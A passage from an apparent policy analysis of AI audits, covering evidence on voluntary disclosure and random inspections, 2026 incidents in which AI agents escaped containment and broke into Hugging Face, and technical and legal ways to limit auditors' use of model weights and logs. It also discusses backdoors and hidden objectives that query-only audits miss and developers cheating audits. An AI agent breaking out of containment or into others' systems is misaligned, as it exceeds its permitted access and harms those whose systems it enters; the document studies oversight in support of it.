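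Other comparisons found no improvement. Among 178 facilities in the chemical industry, those that used the policy and those that didn't had similar trends in toxic emissions afterwards, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that environmental audits had no significant effect on long-term compliance among Michigan companies that generate hazardous waste. These results don't necessarily contradict Toffel and Short's, because air pollution and hazardous waste are different problems and an improvement can fade.

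Companies may also disclose violations to avoid inspections. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that facilities that reported hazardous-waste violations were less likely to be inspected later. Facilities with poor records benefited more in her data than those with good ones, the reverse of what Toffel and Short found for air pollution. She warned that a facility might admit a minor violation in order to face less scrutiny for several years.

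Regulators can reduce that risk by continuing to monitor companies. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes further work by Short, which found that close surveillance did more than explicit threats of punishment to make companies keep their promises to police themselves. For AI, this favours repeated audits, whether or not the law bars fines based on their findings.

### What random inspections achieve

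In all the environmental studies, companies chose whether to come forward, which weakens the evidence. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem by studying a programme in which California's workplace safety agency picked some high-hazard employers for inspection at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales, or put employers out of business.

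*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found a similar result in a larger federal programme. Each randomly assigned inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9%.

This is the best evidence that inspections backed by penalties improve safety, and it is much stronger than anything supporters of a use bar can cite. But it compares inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show whether employers fixed their machines because they feared a fine or because an inspector pointed out an unguarded blade. To separate the two, the agency would have had to inspect another random group without being able to fine them. A workplace inspector can also see many hazards without help, whereas an AI auditor may depend on an engineer to explain why a test result looks strange.

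Publicity may also deter companies. From 2009, the federal workplace agency issued press releases about employers with large penalties. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) estimated that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. A law that barred the use of audit findings in enforcement and also kept the reports secret would lose this deterrent. Illinois will publish its reports, so it could keep the deterrent even if legislators later barred fines based on them.

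Evidence from hospitals suggests that fear isn't always what keeps people quiet. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the US health department's inspector general, took cases of harm that reviewers had found in patients' medical records and asked the hospitals whether staff had reported them internally. Staff had reported only 14% of them, partly because they didn't realise they were supposed to report the rest. The patients left hospital in October 2008, before the federal rules on privileged safety records took effect, so the result doesn't show whether the privilege works. It does suggest that legal protection can't help much when staff don't recognise a problem, such as when an engineer mistakes an AI agent's odd behaviour for a harmless bug and so doesn't mention it to an auditor.

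### The AI incidents of 2026

Events in 2026 give limited evidence of how AI developers behave without a use bar. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, other developers and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed containment failures of their own within weeks. By December, the European Commission and several US states were looking into the incidents. The Commission had learned of some of them from the press rather than the companies.

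The companies disclosed a good deal without any promise of protection, which counts against the idea that developers will say nothing unless the law shields them. But they could hardly have expected to keep these incidents quiet. A company whose servers have been broken into may notice and complain, and once one developer has disclosed an incident, journalists will ask the others. The AI Security Institute disclosed its failure at about the same time, although a government body has much less reason than a company to worry about fines, so fear of enforcement was probably not the main influence on the timing.

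Nobody outside a company would notice that it had skipped a safety test, so we can learn little from the summer's disclosures about findings like this, for which a bar on use in enforcement would matter most. The disclosures were also incomplete, since a regulator that could impose large fines still had to learn of some incidents from the news. A supporter of a bar could argue that the threat of fines made the companies withhold information, and an opponent could argue that they would have withheld more without that threat.

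It is too early to tell whether developers have become more or less open since. Within a few months, the EU began enforcing its law, American investigators started asking questions, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which brings its own disclosure duties. Companies that now answer formal requests are no longer volunteering information, so their answers can't be compared directly with what they published in the summer. If developers disclose fewer escapes in 2027, they may have built better containment, or their lawyers may have told them to say less. Nobody knows how many escapes took place, so the number of disclosures can't show which explanation is right.

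### A test for AI audits

A decisive test would need a list of problems that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them, like the one the hospital investigators had. One team could search a developer's logs and release records for skipped tests and containment failures, then seal the list. A different auditor, who had not seen it, would interview staff. In some audits, chosen at random, the law would bar the use of staff's statements as evidence against them or the company. The ordinary rules would apply in the others. Researchers would compare how many of the listed problems staff disclosed under each rule, and check some months later which ones the developer had fixed.

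In the earlier example, staff know of 20 serious hazards and disclose 5 if findings can lead to fines but 12 under a bar. Researchers would need about 30 listed problems under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, from 25% to 60%, at the usual level of statistical significance. But the bar also made the company less careful and created 3 extra hazards, so the bar breaks even only when staff disclose 8, or 40%. Detecting a rise from 25% to 40% takes about 150 problems under each rule. The real number would be higher, because problems at the same company often share a cause and a manager.

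Protecting only some teams within a company would probably not work, because staff talk to each other, and a manager who fears a fine for what one team says may tell all of them to be careful. Each developer could instead have protected audits in some years and ordinary ones in others, in random order. The sealed lists would then also show whether companies break more rules in the years when they can't be fined. With so few large developers, this would take many years, and a company might behave well in a protected year because it expected an ordinary audit in the next.

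Congress would have to authorise the experiment, because an auditor's promise wouldn't bind prosecutors. Illinois could prepare for it without changing who may be fined. A separate team could compile sealed lists of known problems during the first compulsory audits in 2028. The state would then at least learn what share of those problems staff disclose when their employer can be fined, which nobody knows now.

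## Whether purpose limits on weights and logs can be enforced

Engineers will speak more freely under a protective law only if they believe auditors will obey it. A developer's lawyers likewise worry that auditors will misuse its files. A statute can allow an auditor to use weights and logs only for judging safety, but someone must also prevent other uses, or at least detect them.

An agency that keeps a copy of a model's weights can test the model for years, for any purpose, without the developer knowing. A promise to delete the copy doesn't help much, because nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a file. A purpose limit on weights therefore has to control which computations people run, and the surest way to do that is never to give the auditor a copy.

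An auditor can misuse what she learns from a log without running anything. If she reads that an executive joked about misleading investors, no rule can make her forget it, so a purpose limit on logs has to restrict what the developer shows her.

### Testing weights without handing them over

The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to work on the developer's premises. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed with the company beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. These terms set a strict purpose limit, but they also gave the company under investigation influence over what was examined and reported.

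Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list ways that other industries supervise visitors, including temporary accounts that expire automatically, rooms for reading documents, escorts, and records of which files each visitor opened. These measures make it hard for an auditor to take the weights. They do less to limit what she runs during her visit, because the employee watching her screen has to understand each command to know whether it serves the agreed purpose. The developer must also trust her not to disclose what she learned afterwards. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, think that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

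The auditor has to trust the developer too. The New York Times and other newspapers, which are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, inspected its training data in 2024 on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. That November, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the newspapers' search data from one of the machines. They recovered most of the files but not the folder structure, so the newspapers' experts had to repeat some of their work. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

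With query-only access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the auditor sends questions over the internet. The developer sees every question and can block any that falls outside the agreed purpose. But a developer that sees the tests can train its next model to pass them. The European Commission can guard against this by having the developer switch off its logging. Charnock and colleagues point out that even with query-only access, an evaluator who sees the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can work out details of its size and architecture.

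The auditor has to trust that the servers are running the model the developer sells and not one that behaves better. Casper and colleagues describe deeper remote access, in which the auditor submits programs that examine the inside of the model without copying it. They recommend a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests, because some results would let her reconstruct parts of the weights.

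#### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, use one to hide a developer's model from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. Their procedure has five main steps:

1. One side rents a computer with an enclave and starts it with agreed software.
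2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the signature and the fingerprint, which is called attestation.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the auditor uploads the tests.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own if a program confirms that they use only functions from a harmless list.
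5. The enclave runs the code if both sides approve, sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it, and shuts down.

The approval in the last two steps is the purpose limit. An auditor who wanted to check whether the model recites copyrighted novels would have to submit new code, which the developer could refuse. She has no copy to test after the enclave shuts down.

The first working systems were very expensive. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one built on Amazon's servers with a compressed version of Llama-3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model. The enclave could not use graphics chips (GPUs), which normally run AI models. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure seems to compare a GPU with an ordinary processor and leave out the enclave. Its price table gives $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the enclave,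 about 48 times the $0.12 on a GPU. Compression also helped lower the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%, so the audited model was not quite the same as the original.

Newer GPUs have their own encryption, which has removed most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of about 1% to 3% on well-configured machines, including in tests of a model with 229 billion parameters. With standard settings, it was 30% to 40%. They work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the encryption prevents unauthorized access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports an earlier comparison of Llama models in which the slowdown was under 7% with 8 billion parameters and almost zero with 70 billion.

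Trask and colleagues tried their procedure on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google DeepMind model, with unpublished safety prompts. The auditors still had to trust Google a good deal, because Google made the model, owned the cloud computer, and signed and verified the attestation. Outsiders could not check the enclave's operating system by rebuilding it exactly, because each build needs private signing keys. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so nobody could inspect all of it or confirm that it used only listed functions. AVERI, a nonprofit that carried out the audit, knew about these limits and accepted them.

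Everyone who uses an enclave must also trust the chip manufacturers. If a chip's secret key leaks, an impostor can sign a false fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues cite several demonstrated attacks on such chips and point out that one broken enclave can expose both the weights and the tests.

Attestation proves which program ran, but someone has to read the program and decide whether it serves the agreed purpose. A developer who makes that decision can veto an awkward test, while a regulator who can overrule the developer can also approve a test that has little to do with safety. A neutral technical referee would be better, though few people have the skills and are independent of both sides. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were already a bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

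#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer could use one to prove a test result without the weights leaving its computers, even in encrypted form. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the auditor first states what she will measure and which scores would pass. The developer then sends her a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. She chooses the test texts only after receiving it, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model on the texts and sends her the score with a proof that it is correct.

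Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in under half a second. The commitment takes about two more minutes per billion parameters, but the developer makes it only once for each model. Liang and colleagues calculated these estimates by timing the separate operations on artificial data and adding up the times, rather than timing a complete audit.

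The estimates also cover a test of only 512 tokens, which is about a page of text. The record of an AI agent's work can easily run to 100,000 tokens. At 131 seconds for every 512 tokens, a proof for a record that long would take more than seven hours, and the real figure would be higher because longer texts take more time per token. Frontier models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, so for now the method suits short tests of small models.

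This method requires the least trust in the auditor because she has no access to the weights. But she has to know the model's architecture, which developers often keep secret. The developer also sees the texts she uses, so she can't reuse them. She must also check that the model on sale is the one the developer committed to. Liang and colleagues warn that the proof covers one stated property and does not guarantee that a model is safe.

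| Method | What stops a test outside the purpose | Reported cost | What the two sides must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site testing | Supervision by the developer's staff | Six days for three people in the OpenAI case | The auditor's discretion and the developer's machines |
| Query-only access | The developer can block questions | Little beyond normal use of the model | The developer to run the right model and not train on the tests |
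| Secure enclave | Code runs only if both sides approve | 1% to 3% slower if well configured | Chip makers, the cloud company and whoever reviews the code |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The auditor never handles the weights | An estimated 131 seconds for 512 tokens with 13 billion parameters | The mathematics, and that the model on sale is the one tested |

### How much 20 tests can reveal

An enclave can also limit how much information comes out. Suppose a developer and an auditor agree on 20 tests, and the enclave reports only whether the model passed each one. Each pass-or-fail result gives the auditor at most one bit of information, so the full report gives at most 20. A model with 13 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 208 billion bits, so the auditor could not reconstruct any useful part of it from those 20 bits.

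The limit rises quickly if she receives more than passes and fails. At 8 bits for each character of text, the upper limits are:

| What the auditor receives | Most she can learn |
|---|---|
| 20 passes or fails | 20 bits |
| 20 scores between 0 and 1,000 | About 200 bits |
| 1,000 written answers of 2,000 characters each | 16 million bits |
| 1 million logged conversations of 5,000 characters each | 40 billion bits |

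The amount of information a log export can reveal has no fixed limit, because every extra conversation adds to it. Schnabl and colleagues release a single combined result for each audit, so little information can be revealed. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff judged the model's answers themselves, so they probably received far more information than a list of passes and fails. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would guarantee each side learns only the final result.

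The number of bits an auditor learns is a poor guide to how much harm the information can do. Whether a developer ran a promised test is a single bit, and in Illinois it could cost the developer $1 million. Twenty bits are enough to identify one person in a million. If an auditor could ask any 20 yes-or-no questions about a list of a million users, she could halve the list with each answer until one name remained. The two sides therefore have to agree on which questions she may ask, how many answers she may get, and how often she may come back, since running 20 new tests every week can give her 1,040 bits in a year.

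### What agreed tests miss

An auditor limited to agreed tests will mostly find hazards that somebody already suspected. Suppose all 20 tests measure whether a model helps people make weapons. The model could pass every one and still copy passwords whenever it works as an agent, and the auditor would miss it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least query access, because it gives them direct evidence about the system. Casper and colleagues think this is too little for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't try every question, and ordinary test questions often miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. An auditor who can see the model's internal calculations can search for weaknesses much more efficiently. One who can train the model further may find that training it on a few examples restores abilities the developer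 thought it had removed. A developer with a veto might well refuse that kind of test.

Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, but a team with only query access did not. Their own study shows that deeper access helps with some tasks much more than others. In simulated audits, they varied how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, the number of questions, and the size of the program that analysed the answers. More questions and a larger program helped more than deeper access when the auditor was measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Seeing the internal calculations was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

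A developer could therefore safely confine a fairness audit to queries, but an auditor limited to queries would struggle to tell whether the developer was cheating. Goyal and colleagues trained small models for the fairness and cheating experiments, so the trade-off may differ for a frontier model.

According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If they had needed approval for each new test, they would have had little time to follow up anything surprising.

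Approving a kind of test without specifying its questions in advance would help. Liang and colleagues do this by letting the auditor choose her texts after the developer has fixed the weights. A more permissive rule would let her run anything inside the enclave but require approval for whatever she takes out. She would have to use a program to read the answers, because she would leave remembering any she read herself. An AI model could do the exploring, report only dangers within the agreed purpose, and have its memory erased when the enclave shut down. Both sides would then have to trust the model's judgement, which may itself need auditing.

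### Deciding what auditors see in logs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes logs among the extra material that auditors may need for high-stakes questions. The confidentiality terms that Illinois will allow can stop an auditor from copying logs, but she will still remember what she read. An enclave can let a program search the logs without showing them to her, but a person usually has to read the relevant entries eventually.

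Exporting logs to a government safety agency might make it easier for police to get users' conversations. Officials have sought or used chatbot conversations in investigations of crimes including arson, fraud and vandalism, according to the Congressional Research Service. In one arson case, prosecutors say the defendant asked ChatGPT whether he would be at fault if his cigarettes started a fire. The Stored Communications Act, which restricts when companies such as email providers may disclose customers' messages, probably requires police to get a warrant before an AI company hands over such conversations. A safety agency is not that kind of company, so the requirement might not apply to its copy.

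#### Sampling and redaction

A developer can show the auditor a random sample of its logs. That protects most users but easily misses rare events. Suppose a developer has logged 10 million agent runs, and in 5 of them the agent broke into another company's computers. A 1% sample contains 100,000 runs, which is more than anyone could read, yet it has only about a 5% chance of including any of the break-ins. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need about 45% of the runs. Sampling works much better for common problems, such as a safeguard that fails once in a hundred conversations.

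Removing names from logs protects users less than one might expect. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified one woman from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box. Redaction can also remove what the auditor needs. If an agent entered a company's server, for example, the company's name may be the most important word in the log.

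The New York Times case against OpenAI tested both methods on a large scale. The newspapers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample without identifying details, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. Wang thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting access gave users enough protection.

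#### Approved searches

Wang rejected OpenAI's narrower search partly because conversations that did not copy the newspapers' articles could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence. An AI auditor has a similar problem because she often can't tell in advance which log entries will matter. For example, a search for "sandbox escape" would miss an agent that wrote only a network address and a password.

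An auditor can establish some findings with very little reading. To find out whether a developer skipped a promised test, she can ask how many times it ran that test before the release date. If the answer is zero, she has her finding without opening any messages. But the Illinois report must also explain the lapse, so she needs interviews or emails, where she might come across executives discussing what to tell investors. A search confined to test records and agent logs would probably not reach those messages.

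For the intrusion, she could start with technical data, such as which outside computers each agent contacted, and read a log's contents only when something looked wrong. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) similarly argues that the government may generally require cloud companies to report how much computing a customer used, but that demands for encrypted content raise serious constitutional problems. If a customer runs an agent inside the customer's own enclave, the cloud company can't read what happened there, so it may have no readable record to hand over.

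#### Filter teams

A filter team reads the records first and passes on only what the investigators may see. In a federal case about baseball players, investigators ignored this arrangement. The players had agreed in 2003 to anonymous drug tests to find out whether more than 5% of them would test positive, and the results were supposed to remain confidential. Federal agents investigating a company that supplied steroids obtained a warrant for ten players' records from Comprehensive Drug Testing, which ran the programme. They copied a computer directory with the results of hundreds of others.

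In *United States v. Comprehensive Drug Testing* (2010), the federal appeals court for the West Coast ruled against the government over its search of players' drug-test records. The warrant required computer specialists to separate the records of ten players from the rest, but the lead investigator looked through the directory himself and used what he found to seek more warrants. The ruling could not restore the players' anonymity, because newspapers had already published the names of several who had reportedly tested positive.

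The court had gone further in an earlier, 2009 version of its decision. It told judges to insist that prosecutors give up any right to use unrelated evidence found in computer searches, and that specialists or an independent third party sort the data. In 2010 the court moved these instructions to a separate opinion that does not bind other judges. Congress could make them binding by writing them into an AI audit law.

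A filter team reads everything it is given, even if it follows the rules. In 2019 federal agents seized a Baltimore lawyer's emails while investigating him and one of his clients, and a separate team of prosecutors began to sort them. An appeals court stopped this because more than 99% of the emails did not involve that client, and the same prosecutors' office was investigating some of the lawyer's other clients. The team that filters an AI developer's weights and logs should therefore not belong to any agency that could bring a case against the developer. It could be a private firm or staff who work for a judge.

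#### Deletion dates

A deletion date limits how long an agency can find new uses for old data. In November 2003, Army investigators with a warrant for evidence about two clients of Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant, copied everything on his three computers. By the end of 2004 they had separated the relevant files, but they kept the rest. In 2006 tax investigators, who by then suspected Ganias himself, obtained a new warrant and searched the old copies. Ganias had altered the originals, so the evidence survived only because the government had kept files it no longer needed.

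In *United States v. Ganias* (2014), a federal appeals court threw out Stavros Ganias's conviction for tax evasion, holding that the government could not keep files unrelated to its first warrant for years in case they became useful. The full court restored the conviction in 2016 because investigators had relied in good faith on a second warrant to search the files. It declined to decide whether they had been entitled to keep the files. An AI developer that wants audit data deleted should therefore ask for a deadline in the statute, because the courts have not clearly set one.

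A legal demand in another case can also override a deletion date. OpenAI normally removes conversations within 30 days after a user deletes them. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspapers suing it might need them as evidence. The order covered new conversations until late September. The baseball players' union says it had started arranging to destroy the 2003 drug test records when it learned of a subpoena, less than a week after the results became final.

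An auditor who deletes each record as soon as she has checked it leaves less for a subpoena to reach, but she also has less evidence to defend her conclusions. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report for years. Legislators could require auditors to keep each finding and the entries that support it, and to delete everything else within, say, 30 days. The developer would still have the originals, and a court could order it to produce them.

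### Recording the auditor's own searches

When an auditor must search freely, the developer or a supervisor can record each search and check later whether it served the audit's purpose. The FBI's use of surveillance data is the largest test of this approach. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages that Americans send them. The FBI was allowed to search this data for an American's name only if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

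FBI staff often broke this rule. An April 2022 opinion by the surveillance court cited more than 278,000 improper searches. In one case, an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The court knew about the searches because the FBI's system recorded them and Justice Department lawyers reviewed the records. But the recording had not prevented the searches, and the people searched for had no way of finding out about them.

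In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its search system so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, which the system had previously searched by default. Staff also needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches and had to write down a reason before reading what they found about an American.

| | Before the main changes | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that broke the rules, in the FBI's own audits | 18% | 4% |
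| Searches for Americans in a year | About 2,965,000 (to November 2021) | About 119,000 (to November 2022) |

The number of searches fell to 5,518 by 2024. Much of the improvement seems to have come from making careless searches harder rather than from punishing people afterwards. If the 4% rate applied to all 119,000 searches, nearly 4,800 in a year would still have broken the rules.

The figures depend on what the system counts as a search. In October 2025 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that widespread improper searching had stopped. But he described a filter that let FBI staff pick out one person's messages without leaving the usual record of a search. An AI auditor's software could have the same gap. If it records the auditor's search terms but not how she sorts or scrolls through the results, she could read every message from one executive without appearing to search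 for him.

The person who checks the records must also be independent of both the developer and the agency that employs the auditor. A developer that reads the auditor's searches can see what she suspects and prepare an explanation, or warn the staff concerned. The agency has little reason to look for mistakes that would embarrass it. A court-appointed reviewer could keep the records sealed during the audit and check a random sample afterwards. If 5% of 2,000 searches were improper, a random sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only one search was improper, the chance of including it would be 5%.

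### Which breaches can be stopped

| Breach | Can anyone prevent it? | Can anyone detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tests a copy of the weights for another purpose | Yes, if she never has a copy | Hardly ever, once she has one |
| She runs an unapproved test on the developer's servers | Mostly, with an enclave or a proof | Usually, if the system records each test |
| She searches logs for something unrelated | Partly, with approved searches | Yes, if someone independent checks the records |
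| An agency keeps logs after the deletion date | Only if it never receives them | Sometimes, through inspections |
| The auditor tells an official what she remembers | No | Rarely |
| An official uses a legitimate finding as a lead in another case | No | Rarely, unless officials must prove where their evidence came from |

Developers can prevent most misuse of weights at fairly low cost if they trust the hardware and restrict the auditor to approved programs. Approval is the weak point, because the same test can serve two purposes. Measuring how well a model writes malicious code is a normal safety test, but the result is also evidence for anyone who wants to sue the developer over a hacking tool, and an enclave cannot distinguish between the two uses once the result is released.

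Purpose limits on logs are enforced mostly by detecting misuse, which works much better when the misuse is routine than when it happens once. If an agency's staff routinely look up people they shouldn't, they will leave thousands of entries in the audit system for a reviewer to find. But if an auditor reads one message by accident and mentions it informally to a prosecutor, there is no record of the conversation. The prosecutor can then subpoena the original message from the developer, and the audit system won't show what prompted the request.
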